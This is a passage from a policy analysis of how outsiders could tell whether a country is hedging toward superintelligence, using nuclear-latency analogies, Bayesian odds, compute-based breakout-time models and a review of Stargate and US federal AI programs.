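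Enrichment beyond civil need was one of the more useful signs of nuclear hedging. Carlson's *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* cites the industry view that a national enrichment program doesn't pay unless it supplies at least twenty reactors. A country with fewer reactors might still enrich because it distrusts foreign suppliers, so an uneconomic plant is suspicious but not conclusive. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was much harder to explain. Levite and Dalton note that Iran accumulated enough of it for several bombs without a plausible civil purpose, and that no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level. Carlson thinks an enrichment or reprocessing program with no clear civil justification may be the only visible sign that a state is hedging.

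Dalton and colleagues also check whether a country lacks something that a peaceful program would need. A country that enriches uranium for power stations needs a factory to turn it into fuel, and a country with a real space program needs ground stations to receive signals from its satellites. If the factory or the ground stations are missing, the peaceful explanation becomes less likely.

Dalton and colleagues point out that an activity can be very useful for making a bomb without revealing much about intent, or the other way round. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, but civil plants also produce it. An implosion test on a dummy core of depleted uranium produces no fissile material, yet they would treat it as a cause for concern even in a country with no known source of fissile material.

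Dalton and colleagues regard military preparations as compelling evidence of intent, but warn that they may indicate a purpose beyond hedging. These preparations include training special missile or bomber crews and writing operational plans with routes and targets, and in several historical cases they began years before the weapon was ready. Military involvement alone is weaker evidence. Brazil's navy administered the country's nuclear fuel program, and a participant at a workshop summarised by Pilat objected that a program run by the military is not necessarily a military program.

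Illicit procurement is a less useful sign in computing than in nuclear work. Carlson treats it as a strong indicator of undeclared nuclear work, because legitimate civil programs don't depend on it. But American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so an ordinary Chinese business may have a reason to buy them on the black market. Epoch AI describes a case in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to an intermediary that was redirecting them to China. Such smuggling shows that buyers badly want the chips, but commerce could explain that as well as hedging could.

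Computing also has no equivalent of the 20 percent uranium enrichment level, above which there are few legitimate peaceful uses. Customers can find a use for almost any amount of compute, so an outsider has to look at how a government arranges its machines and what it has prepared to do with them.

### Seven signs in a compute program

Idle capacity is perhaps the closest parallel to enriching uranium beyond civil need, because a company loses money on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data center one year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime. But a badly planned subsidy can also leave chips unused, which may explain low utilisation in China, and a government worried about foreign supply may want a reserve. A hedger may not leave any chips idle, since it could let customers use them and interrupt their work later.

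Outsiders can check whether a data center's chips are idle by measuring its electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains that the energy supplied to a data center can be used to roughly estimate how much computation happens there. Heat is a less reliable indicator. Harper (2026), in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*, describes 13 years of satellite observations of 12 data centers near Tokyo, in which waste heat from the servers barely warmed the surrounding land at night. A thermal image is useful only if it is sharp enough to show the cooling equipment. SatVu (2025), a company that takes such images from space, published one of a bitcoin-mining data center in Texas with a resolution of 3.5 meters. Neither electricity measurements nor thermal images would show why the chips were idle.

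A government that is hedging would want the legal power to requisition chips, but so would one that is openly pursuing superintelligence or preparing for a cutoff. Many countries also have general emergency powers that let officials take over private property, and laws written long before modern AI are not evidence of a plan for it. The American powers need separate treatment for this reason. A rule that names AI chips and lets the government assign them to a single training run would be much stronger evidence. Outsiders can look for such a rule in statutes, subsidy conditions and any published contracts, but not in a classified annex.

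A more technical sign of hedging is a cluster whose chips are linked for one large training run. Inference divides easily into separate jobs, so scattered sites can often do it cheaply. Training a very large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, which calls for expensive fast connections. A government that paid for these connections when its users needed only inference would be buying the ability to train. But AI companies also buy them to train their own models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Texas site holds the equivalent of about a million H100s. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, and OpenAI's business is enough to explain a cluster of that size. A similar cluster would be stronger evidence of hedging in a country where no developer had asked for one.

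The size of a cluster is fairly easy to check, because analysts can estimate its power by counting the cooling units in satellite images. Using this method, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, a data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, against a published figure of 300. Company announcements are less reliable. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed even the foundations were unfinished.

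Satellites can't see the connections between chips inside the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden data centers, and the same records might reveal an unusual order of networking equipment. Inspections would be a better option if the owner agreed to them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors measure power and network traffic and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

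Security beyond commercial need could mean that a government expects spies or saboteurs. We would expect it from a government pursuing superintelligence, whether openly or secretly, but also at any data center that handles military secrets for unrelated reasons. Commercial security is weak enough for unusual protection to stand out. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a 2025 report that judged security at leading AI laboratories completely inadequate against attacks by states. As companies try to protect their models from theft, however, commercial security should improve, making extra protection weaker evidence. Satellite images show fences and guarded entrances, and job advertisements may mention security clearances, but defenses against hackers are mostly invisible from outside.

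A standing research team matters because a country cannot store expertise as it can store uranium. But a state laboratory that trains models may also exist to help domestic industry, or to adapt open models in case foreign ones become unavailable. Outsiders can examine the team's publications, its hiring and the scale of its work. Experiments that only make sense as preparation for a frontier training run would favour hedging or pursuit over the other explanations. A country whose companies already train frontier models may not need a state team.

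Written conversion plans and exercises are the best evidence on the list, because a government has no reason to produce them for commerce or for most industrial policy. Insurance is still a serious rival explanation, because Ward-Jackson and McBride's proposal for Europe also calls for exercises and advance planning. What the plans and exercises prepare for therefore matters more than whether they exist. Preparing to keep hospital software running is insurance, while preparing to move most of a country's chips to a training run larger than its own services require looks like preparation for superintelligence.

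Plans of this sort are difficult to find. Satellites can't detect them, and the most likely sources are leaks, whistleblowers, budget documents and spies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible for detecting secret AI projects in general, and ready for use in under a year. A full exercise would be harder to conceal than a document, because customers would notice that their machines had stopped.

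Official talk of an option is the easiest sign to check and also to fake. Salehi's comparison of Iran's nuclear work to car parts was informative because Iran had made many of the parts. A minister who says the country could build superintelligence if it had to may be bluffing, courting investors or repeating a speechwriter's phrase. A country openly pursuing superintelligence would make bolder statements, and a cautious hedger might say nothing. Talk of an option deserves more weight if it appears in a formal, funded strategy, or if officials repeat it to an ally while negotiating over access to models.

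### How far the evidence should move an opinion

An analyst can use odds to calculate how much a new sign changes the probability that a country is hedging. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance that the country is hedging for every nine that it is not, or a probability of 10 percent. To update the odds, the analyst estimates how probable the sign would be if the country were hedging, divides that by how probable it would be under the rival explanation, and multiplies the odds by the result. The following numbers are illustrative, not measured.

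Suppose industrial policy is the only rival explanation, and the probability that a country is hedging starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The government then subsidises a large cluster, which has a probability of 0.9 if the country is hedging and 0.8 if it is pursuing industrial policy. Dividing 0.9 by 0.8 gives 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 9 and the probability of hedging rises to about 11 percent. Even if a hedging country were certain to subsidise such a cluster, the probability would rise to only about 12 percent.

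Next, a leaked document shows that the government plans to requisition the chips for a single training run. Such a plan has a probability of 0.5 under hedging and 0.02 under industrial policy, so it is 25 times as likely under hedging. The odds in favor of hedging rise to about 28 to 9, or a probability of about 76 percent. The plan is much stronger evidence than the size of the cluster, which both explanations predicted, because only hedging predicted the plan.

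The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | After the cluster | After the requisition plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 11% | 76% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 99 | 1% | 22% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 3 | 27% | 90% |
| Cluster has a probability of 0.4 under industrial policy | 20% | 86% |
| Plan has a probability of 0.2 under hedging | 11% | 56% |
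| Plan has a probability of 0.1 under industrial policy | 11% | 38% |
| Plan has a probability of 0.25 under the rival explanation | 11% | 20% |

The result is most sensitive to the 0.02, the chance that a government with no interest in superintelligence would write such a plan anyway. If that chance is one in four, as in the last row, the plan raises the probability of hedging only to 20 percent. One in four might be realistic for a government that fears a cutoff and wants to train a substitute model. An analyst who found such a plan would therefore have to read it closely and rule out insurance against a cutoff before treating it as decisive evidence of hedging.

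The cluster and the plan may not distinguish hedging from open pursuit. Suppose that the starting odds are eight for industrial policy, one for open pursuit and one for hedging, and that a country in open pursuit is as likely as a hedger to have both the cluster and the plan. Once both are observed, hedging and open pursuit each have a probability of about 44 percent, and industrial policy has 12 percent. The plan makes the economic explanation much less likely, but it doesn't show whether the government is holding back. Only evidence about the government's current training runs and stated aims could settle that.

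Analysts also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose they find the requisition plan and then learn that officials rehearsed it. A government that has written a plan may well rehearse it whatever its purpose, so the rehearsal adds much less evidence than the plan did. Multiplying the odds by 25 again would wrongly raise the original 76 percent to almost 99.

Failing to find a plan is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one. If an analyst were certain that no plan existed, the probability after the cluster would fall from 11 percent to 6 percent. If the search had only a one-in-five chance of finding an existing plan, finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 10 percent.

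## Estimating how far a country's compute leaves it from superintelligence

If a government is probably hedging, the next question is how close it is to superintelligence. Nuclear analysts measure closeness by breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach the final capability after deciding to pursue it. In October 2023, Iran's breakout time was down to weeks, at least for producing the uranium. Other governments care about breakout time because it limits how long they would have to react. It also indicates whether a state could be at the threshold.

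For AI, the estimate depends on how superintelligence would come about, which nobody knows. If a single enormous training run could produce it, breakout time depends mostly on how many chips a country can use at once. If it would instead emerge from a longer period of research in which AI systems do much of the work, additional chips help less and the country's starting point matters more.

### One very large training run

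The simpler model treats superintelligence as the product of one training run that needs a certain number of operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. An analyst counts the country's AI chips and converts them to a common unit, since some are much faster than others. The next two estimates are what share of the chips the government could gather for one purpose, and how long gathering them would take. Dividing the required operations by the speed of the gathered chips gives the length of the run:

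breakout time = gathering time + required operations ÷ (chips × share gathered × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100 percent in large training runs, partly because chips wait for data from one another.

Suppose a country has one million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips together perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so a 90-day run would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations. If superintelligence required 10²⁸ operations, the run would take about 289 days with every chip in the country, or about 7.9 years with a tenth of them.

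The requirement of 10²⁸ operations is an assumption, because AI has no agreed quantity like the 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors use. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the largest training run known in July 2025, for xAI's Grok 3, used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The assumed requirement is 25 times that. Companies may well exceed it without producing superintelligence, which would show that the assumption was too low.

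The table shows how the length of the run changes with the assumptions. It leaves out the gathering time.

| Assumption | Whole stock | A tenth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 10²⁸, fixed stock | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| Requirement of 10²⁷ | 29 days | 289 days |
| Requirement of 10²⁹ | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| Better algorithms halve the original requirement | 145 days | 4.0 years |
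| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 204 days | 2.0 years |
| Halved requirement and growing stock | 118 days | 1.5 years |

Halving the required operations has the same effect as doubling the chips. The growth rate comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The last two rows assume that the country's capacity grows at the same rate and that its new chips are added to the run as they arrive.

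Growth makes the most difference when the run is long, and it lets a government that keeps buying chips wait a while without falling too far behind its earliest possible finish. Suppose the government does nothing for a year, while its stock of chips grows 3.3-fold and better algorithms halve the computation required. It then starts a run on a tenth of the larger stock and adds no more chips. The run takes about 1.2 years, so it ends 2.2 years after the government could first have begun. A run that began at once on a tenth of the original million chips, and never changed its chips or methods, would take 7.9 years.

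The growth may not last. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts annual spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $1 trillion and suggests that the leading developers cannot keep quadrupling their compute for many more years unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

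### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, largely from customs records, that about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, that this method works because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

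China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI measures computing power by converting every chip to H100-equivalents according to its peak number of operations per second. This unit is reasonable for training but less suitable for inference, which also depends on how fast a chip can move data. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew only 2.6-fold.

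Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If the national shares since 2022 also held for that total, the United States had about 14 million and China about 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million were operating in data centers by then, depending on how long a chip takes to go from sale to service.

The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI still doubts that smugglers have brought in the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the largest American companies. The Federal Reserve (2026) counts only verified Chinese clusters and treats the result as a lower bound. Counting chips by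 location can also mislead, because chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's total.

With these totals and the assumed requirement of 10²⁸ operations, the training run would take the following times.

| Share of chips gathered | United States, about 14 million | China, about 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 days | 145 days |
| 40 percent | 52 days | 1.0 year |
| 10 percent | 207 days | 4.0 years |

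A different requirement would change every entry in proportion. The sevenfold difference between the two countries would stay the same as long as each could gather the same share of its chips. In this model, China would overtake the United States if it could gather all of its chips and the United States could gather only a tenth of its own. This case is extreme, but it shows why the authority to redirect chips can matter as much as the number of chips.

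### Gathering the chips

No government could easily put every AI chip in the country on one project, because most are already in use. Companies use them to select social media posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers, or run chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In an older study of whether AI training could keep growing through 2030, Epoch AI assumed that a company could use only 10 to 40 percent of the existing supply for one training run. The table above uses the same range.

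In the United States, a single developer could probably gather a tenth of the country's compute even without government help. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 12 percent of the American total. If the government wanted to gather more, it would have few owners to deal with, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that time, according to Epoch AI. Compute is harder to gather where the chips are spread across many smaller sites. This may be the case in China, where one of the largest AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

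During the gathering time, officials would have to settle who pays the displaced customers, and engineers might have to install faster connections between sites. They would also have to install any new chips, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. A developer then has to do smaller trial runs before it can trust a very large one, and extra chips do little to shorten that sequence. Berg and Ho think this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. An electricity shortage would add further delay, as would export controls in China's case.

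Berg and Ho also estimated what the United States could train if it did gather its chips. They imagined a government-initiated project that pools private companies' compute and costs about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Apollo's share, 0.8 percent, would be about $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips to perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. A second estimate, based on extending the trend in Nvidia's American sales, gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

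Berg and Ho settled on a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4 and twenty times the 10²⁸ assumed above. At the speed used in the worked example, the 27 million chips would perform only about 9 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. Much of the difference arises because Berg and Ho assume that the chips calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, which doubles their speed.

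The estimate dates from July 2025 and is probably out of date. If the American stock has grown as fast as the world's, it passed 27 million H100-equivalents during 2026. Berg and Ho calculated that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, while OpenAI's forecast for its data centers in 2027, quoted by Epoch AI, is in the low double digits of gigawatts. A single company may therefore soon have more power than they calculated the whole national project would need.

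Pooling would still give the United States an advantage. Berg and Ho found that just putting the country's compute under one organization would multiply the compute of its largest project by four or five, and let training runs reach a given size about a year sooner. They did not predict that such a project would happen, and they warned that a war over Taiwan, the sort of crisis that might prompt one, could cut off the supply of chips.

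### Superintelligence through AI-assisted research

The second model drops the idea of a single decisive run. AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which help with the next ones, and superintelligence comes at the end of the sequence. The equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* describe this process, and the central one is short:

speed of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is capability, on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. K is total compute, and x is the share used for research on making models more capable. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises with F because better models are better research assistants. Gan assumes that it increases tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. The exponent ε determines how much additional compute helps. Gan sets it at one half, so the speed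 of progress rises with the square root of research compute.

If two countries have equally capable models but one has ten times as much research compute, φ(F) is the same for both and only the compute term differs. Research in the country with less compute is then slower by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. In the single-run model it would be ten times slower.

Even that overstates the delay, because compute keeps growing while the smaller country works. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) derives how long the passage from 0 to 1 takes for a developer that devotes less compute to research. At full speed it takes 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so research capacity, which follows its square root, doubles every twelve. The total research a developer has done after T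 months is then proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. For a country with a tenth of the compute, that quantity has to grow √10 times as large before the work is finished:

2^(T/12) − 1 = √10 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

A country with a tenth of the compute would take about 33 months to reach superintelligence, 15 months longer than the country with more compute. With a sevenfold gap, like the one between the United States and China, the country with less compute would take about 31 months, provided that both start from equally capable models, expand their compute at the same rate and give the same share of it to research.

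A country that starts behind can also learn from the leader. Gan models such a follower's progress as the sum of its own research and what it learns from the frontier, for instance by reading papers or studying released models. Learning from the frontier closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. It provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so Gan's follower, which starts six months behind, needs twelve months to catch up with a halted leader. Two countries with equally good models can have very different breakout times if their compute differs. A follower equally far behind but with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it learned nothing from the leader.

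Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a developer that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path exactly, one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its total compute has quadrupled in the meantime. This matters for hedging because a government that waits while its data centers multiply would need to convert a shrinking share of them to keep to the same schedule. The conversion would disrupt fewer customers and might be harder for outsiders to notice.

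Rivals might also notice the danger late. On Gan's full-speed path, AI takes about 15 of the 18 months to reach the middle of the capability scale, then covers the other half in three. A rival that judged the danger by the latest model's capability would think the country was only halfway up the scale when three months remained.

All of these results depend on inputs that Gan presents as a scenario, not as estimates. If research were twice as productive at every level of capability, the 18 months would shrink to about 11. The model also starts only when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so a government that decided to break out earlier would need additional time to reach that point. The model ends with an AI that surpasses every scientist, but such an AI may still not surpass humans in all strategically relevant activities, such as diplomacy or war. The model is no more exact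 a measure of breakout time than the single-run calculation, but it gives a better idea of the effect a compute gap might have if AI is already doing much of the research.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

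Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured the pace of improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and that month (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible explanations are that the tests understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models and that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

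These findings make the second model more credible, since AI assistance appears to speed up research more than the growth in compute would. They don't establish the numbers in Gan's equation. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and research includes a good deal of work that is harder to score. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

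METR also measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 METR put the longest horizon at about an hour, on mostly software tasks, and found that horizons were doubling in a matter of months. Gan's model starts when AI automates machine learning engineering, and the trend suggests that this point is getting closer. The trend doesn't give a date, because an AI could complete very long programming tasks and still be unable to run a research project.

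An outsider estimating a country's breakout time would have much less to work with than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even people with access to that evidence can disagree about how far a company has come. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

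### What chip counts can and cannot predict

A serious objection to both models is that chips and data centers, which outsiders can observe, do not forecast capability well. At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, yet Epoch AI described it the following May as spending heavily to catch up in frontier AI. Google owned about 5 million, while Anthropic had access to perhaps a little over 1 million. But in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Bogaart and colleagues report. Anthropic had rented much more compute by then, but a ranking by chips owned at the start of the year would have put the companies in the wrong order.

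Much of this mismatch arises because owning chips is different from training with them. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its own to choose posts and advertisements. The correlation of more than 95 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite is for the compute used for a particular model, which satellite images can't show. The same mismatch appears among countries. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI considers open models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek not too far behind the best in quality.

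A country's breakout time depends partly on things that leave no physical trace. A team that found a much better training method would shorten it immediately, without buying a chip or drawing more power. Nobody therefore knows enough to report that a country is "289 days from superintelligence."

The calculation is more useful for ruling countries out. A country with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years of continuous work to repeat the Grok 3 training run, and about 79 years to perform 10²⁸ operations. Such a country is unlikely to reach superintelligence soon through one large training run of its own, whatever superintelligence turns out to require. This conclusion is strong, but a research breakthrough could change it.

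The estimate also helps an analyst decide what to investigate. In the single-run model, raising the share of a country's chips used for the run from 10 to 40 percent shortens the run as much as quadrupling the national stock. Buying that many chips might take a country more than a year and would be hard to hide. A law or contract that let the government take over existing chips could have the same effect much sooner. An analyst with limited time might learn more from the terms of a government's data center subsidies than from another count of the data centers.

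During an agreed pause, breakout time shrinks as compute grows, even if AI models don't improve, so counting chips can reveal a change that testing the models would miss. A year into the pause in Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 8.6 months. Inspectors who needed ten months to detect cheating would have been fast enough at the start but would now be too late. Anyone relying on such an agreement would have to keep counting chips to know how quickly inspectors must detect cheating.

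## The United States: Stargate and the federal programs

Stargate is a private project to build data centers for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It looks like a government program mainly because Donald Trump launched it from the White House. He appeared there on January 21, 2025, his second day back in office, with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. Trump called Stargate "the largest AI infrastructure project in history", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure* (2025).

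The federal government also has its own AI programs, but it controls far fewer chips than the companies do. Whether the United States is hedging therefore depends on what the companies do with their chips and how far the government could direct them.

### Who pays for Stargate, and what exists so far

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that planned to invest $500 billion over four years in infrastructure solely for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, a state-backed investment fund from Abu Dhabi. *Tech heavyweights to invest $500 billion in new US AI mega-project* (Wooden, 2025) reports that SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Stargate's first shareholders therefore included a foreign government's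 fund but not the American government.

Trump's contribution to Stargate was political. At the launch, he offered to use emergency declarations to speed up construction, especially of the power plants the companies would need. Stargate counts as a national compute program only because of this support.

The Stargate announcement promised "a strategic capability" for the national security of America and its allies, but also hundreds of thousands of jobs and the re-industrialization of the country. A company that wanted a new president's help had good reason to mention all of these. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) described Stargate as OpenAI's investment vehicle and the company as taking advantage of the publicity around the new administration.

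By December 2026, almost half of the four years had passed. The main site in operation is the campus in Abilene, Texas, which has the equivalent of about a million H100s. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranks it first among the data centers under construction in the state. A second site, in New Mexico, is still under construction and should reach about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. At both sites, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

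Other companies are building further sites, so "Stargate" now refers to many sites with different owners and one main customer, OpenAI. Vantage Data Centers is constructing a campus called Stargate Frontier for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that construction was well underway in October and that in November the state permitted 620 gas engines to power the campus. OpenAI has also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, as Deutscher (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

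Most of this capacity is still a plan. Eighteen months after the launch, the organizers still had to prove they could turn a $500 billion idea into working data centers, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian account of an American trade report. Local politics is one risk. Texas stopped issuing permits for data centers' gas plants for two months in autumn 2026, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to pause all data center permits. After the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Washington's response to such restrictions will help show whether it is counting on these sites in an emergency, since a government that was would try hard to override the restrictions.

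### What the federal programs are for

Trump's AI policy began with an order in January 2025. As quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, it aimed to sustain and enhance American "dominance" in AI to promote human flourishing, the economy and national security. The order led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which makes more than ninety recommendations on regulation, infrastructure and foreign policy but provides no computing capacity itself. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI innovation and security summarises the plan as a call to remove rules that hold the industry back.

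On the day the plan appeared, Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of the whole American AI "stack", from chips to finished applications. The order, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), presents worldwide use of American AI as a source of continued dominance. This fits industrial policy well, because a government that saw AI chips mainly as a means to build a decisive weapon would be reluctant to sell them abroad, even to friendly countries. But Washington restricts sales to China, so it does not treat chips as ordinary goods.

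The government is also offering land for AI data centers. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Three of them once produced material for nuclear weapons, but the department had practical reasons to choose them all, including ample space and existing power lines. Joe Biden had ordered a similar program in his last week as president. Private developers are to pay for, build and run the data centers. As landlord, the government would have no special claim on the chips unless a lease gave it one, so the leases are the first place to look for signs of hedging.

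The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is more clearly a government project. The Department of Energy (2025) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. PYMNTS reports that the department is to link its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform where AI agents can test hypotheses and run simulations. The energy secretary runs the program under the general leadership of the president's science adviser, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*.

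Genesis builds on a national network of research computing that the Department of Energy first proposed in 2020 and developed further under Biden, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025). The 2020 proposal came two years before ChatGPT, so hopes or fears about superintelligence can hardly explain where the idea came from.

The government's own AI chips are most visible at the department's laboratories. In October 2025 Nvidia and the department announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, one with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and one with 10,000. A Blackwell chip performs somewhat more than twice as many operations a second as an H100, so together the two machines would equal about 250,000 H100s. The following table assumes, for comparison, a training run of 10²⁸ operations at 40 percent utilisation.

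| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The two Argonne machines | 250,000 | 3.2 years |
| Stargate in Abilene | 1 million | 289 days |
| Stargate in New Mexico, projected for late 2028 | 5.1 million | 57 days |
| All American AI chips at the end of 2025 | about 14 million | 21 days |

The Argonne machines would have less than 2 percent of the country's capacity, and scientists need them for other work. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also have computers but do not publish the full details. Unless the secret systems are enormous, the government would need the companies' chips for any serious attempt at superintelligence.

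### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose purpose, he said, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It has the most suggestive name of any federal body, and its name and stated purpose could be read as evidence that the government is openly pursuing superintelligence.

Trump changed what "super intelligence" means in federal usage on September 29, when he signed an order telling agencies to write it wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI, which includes ordinary software. Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had asked his social media followers to choose between two alternatives, and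 "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a fuller definition for Congress.

Searching American documents from October 2026 onward for "superintelligence" will therefore return many false positives. Trump's use of "continue" in his sentence about the Force suggests that he means existing AI, since a country cannot continue to lead in a technology that nobody has built.

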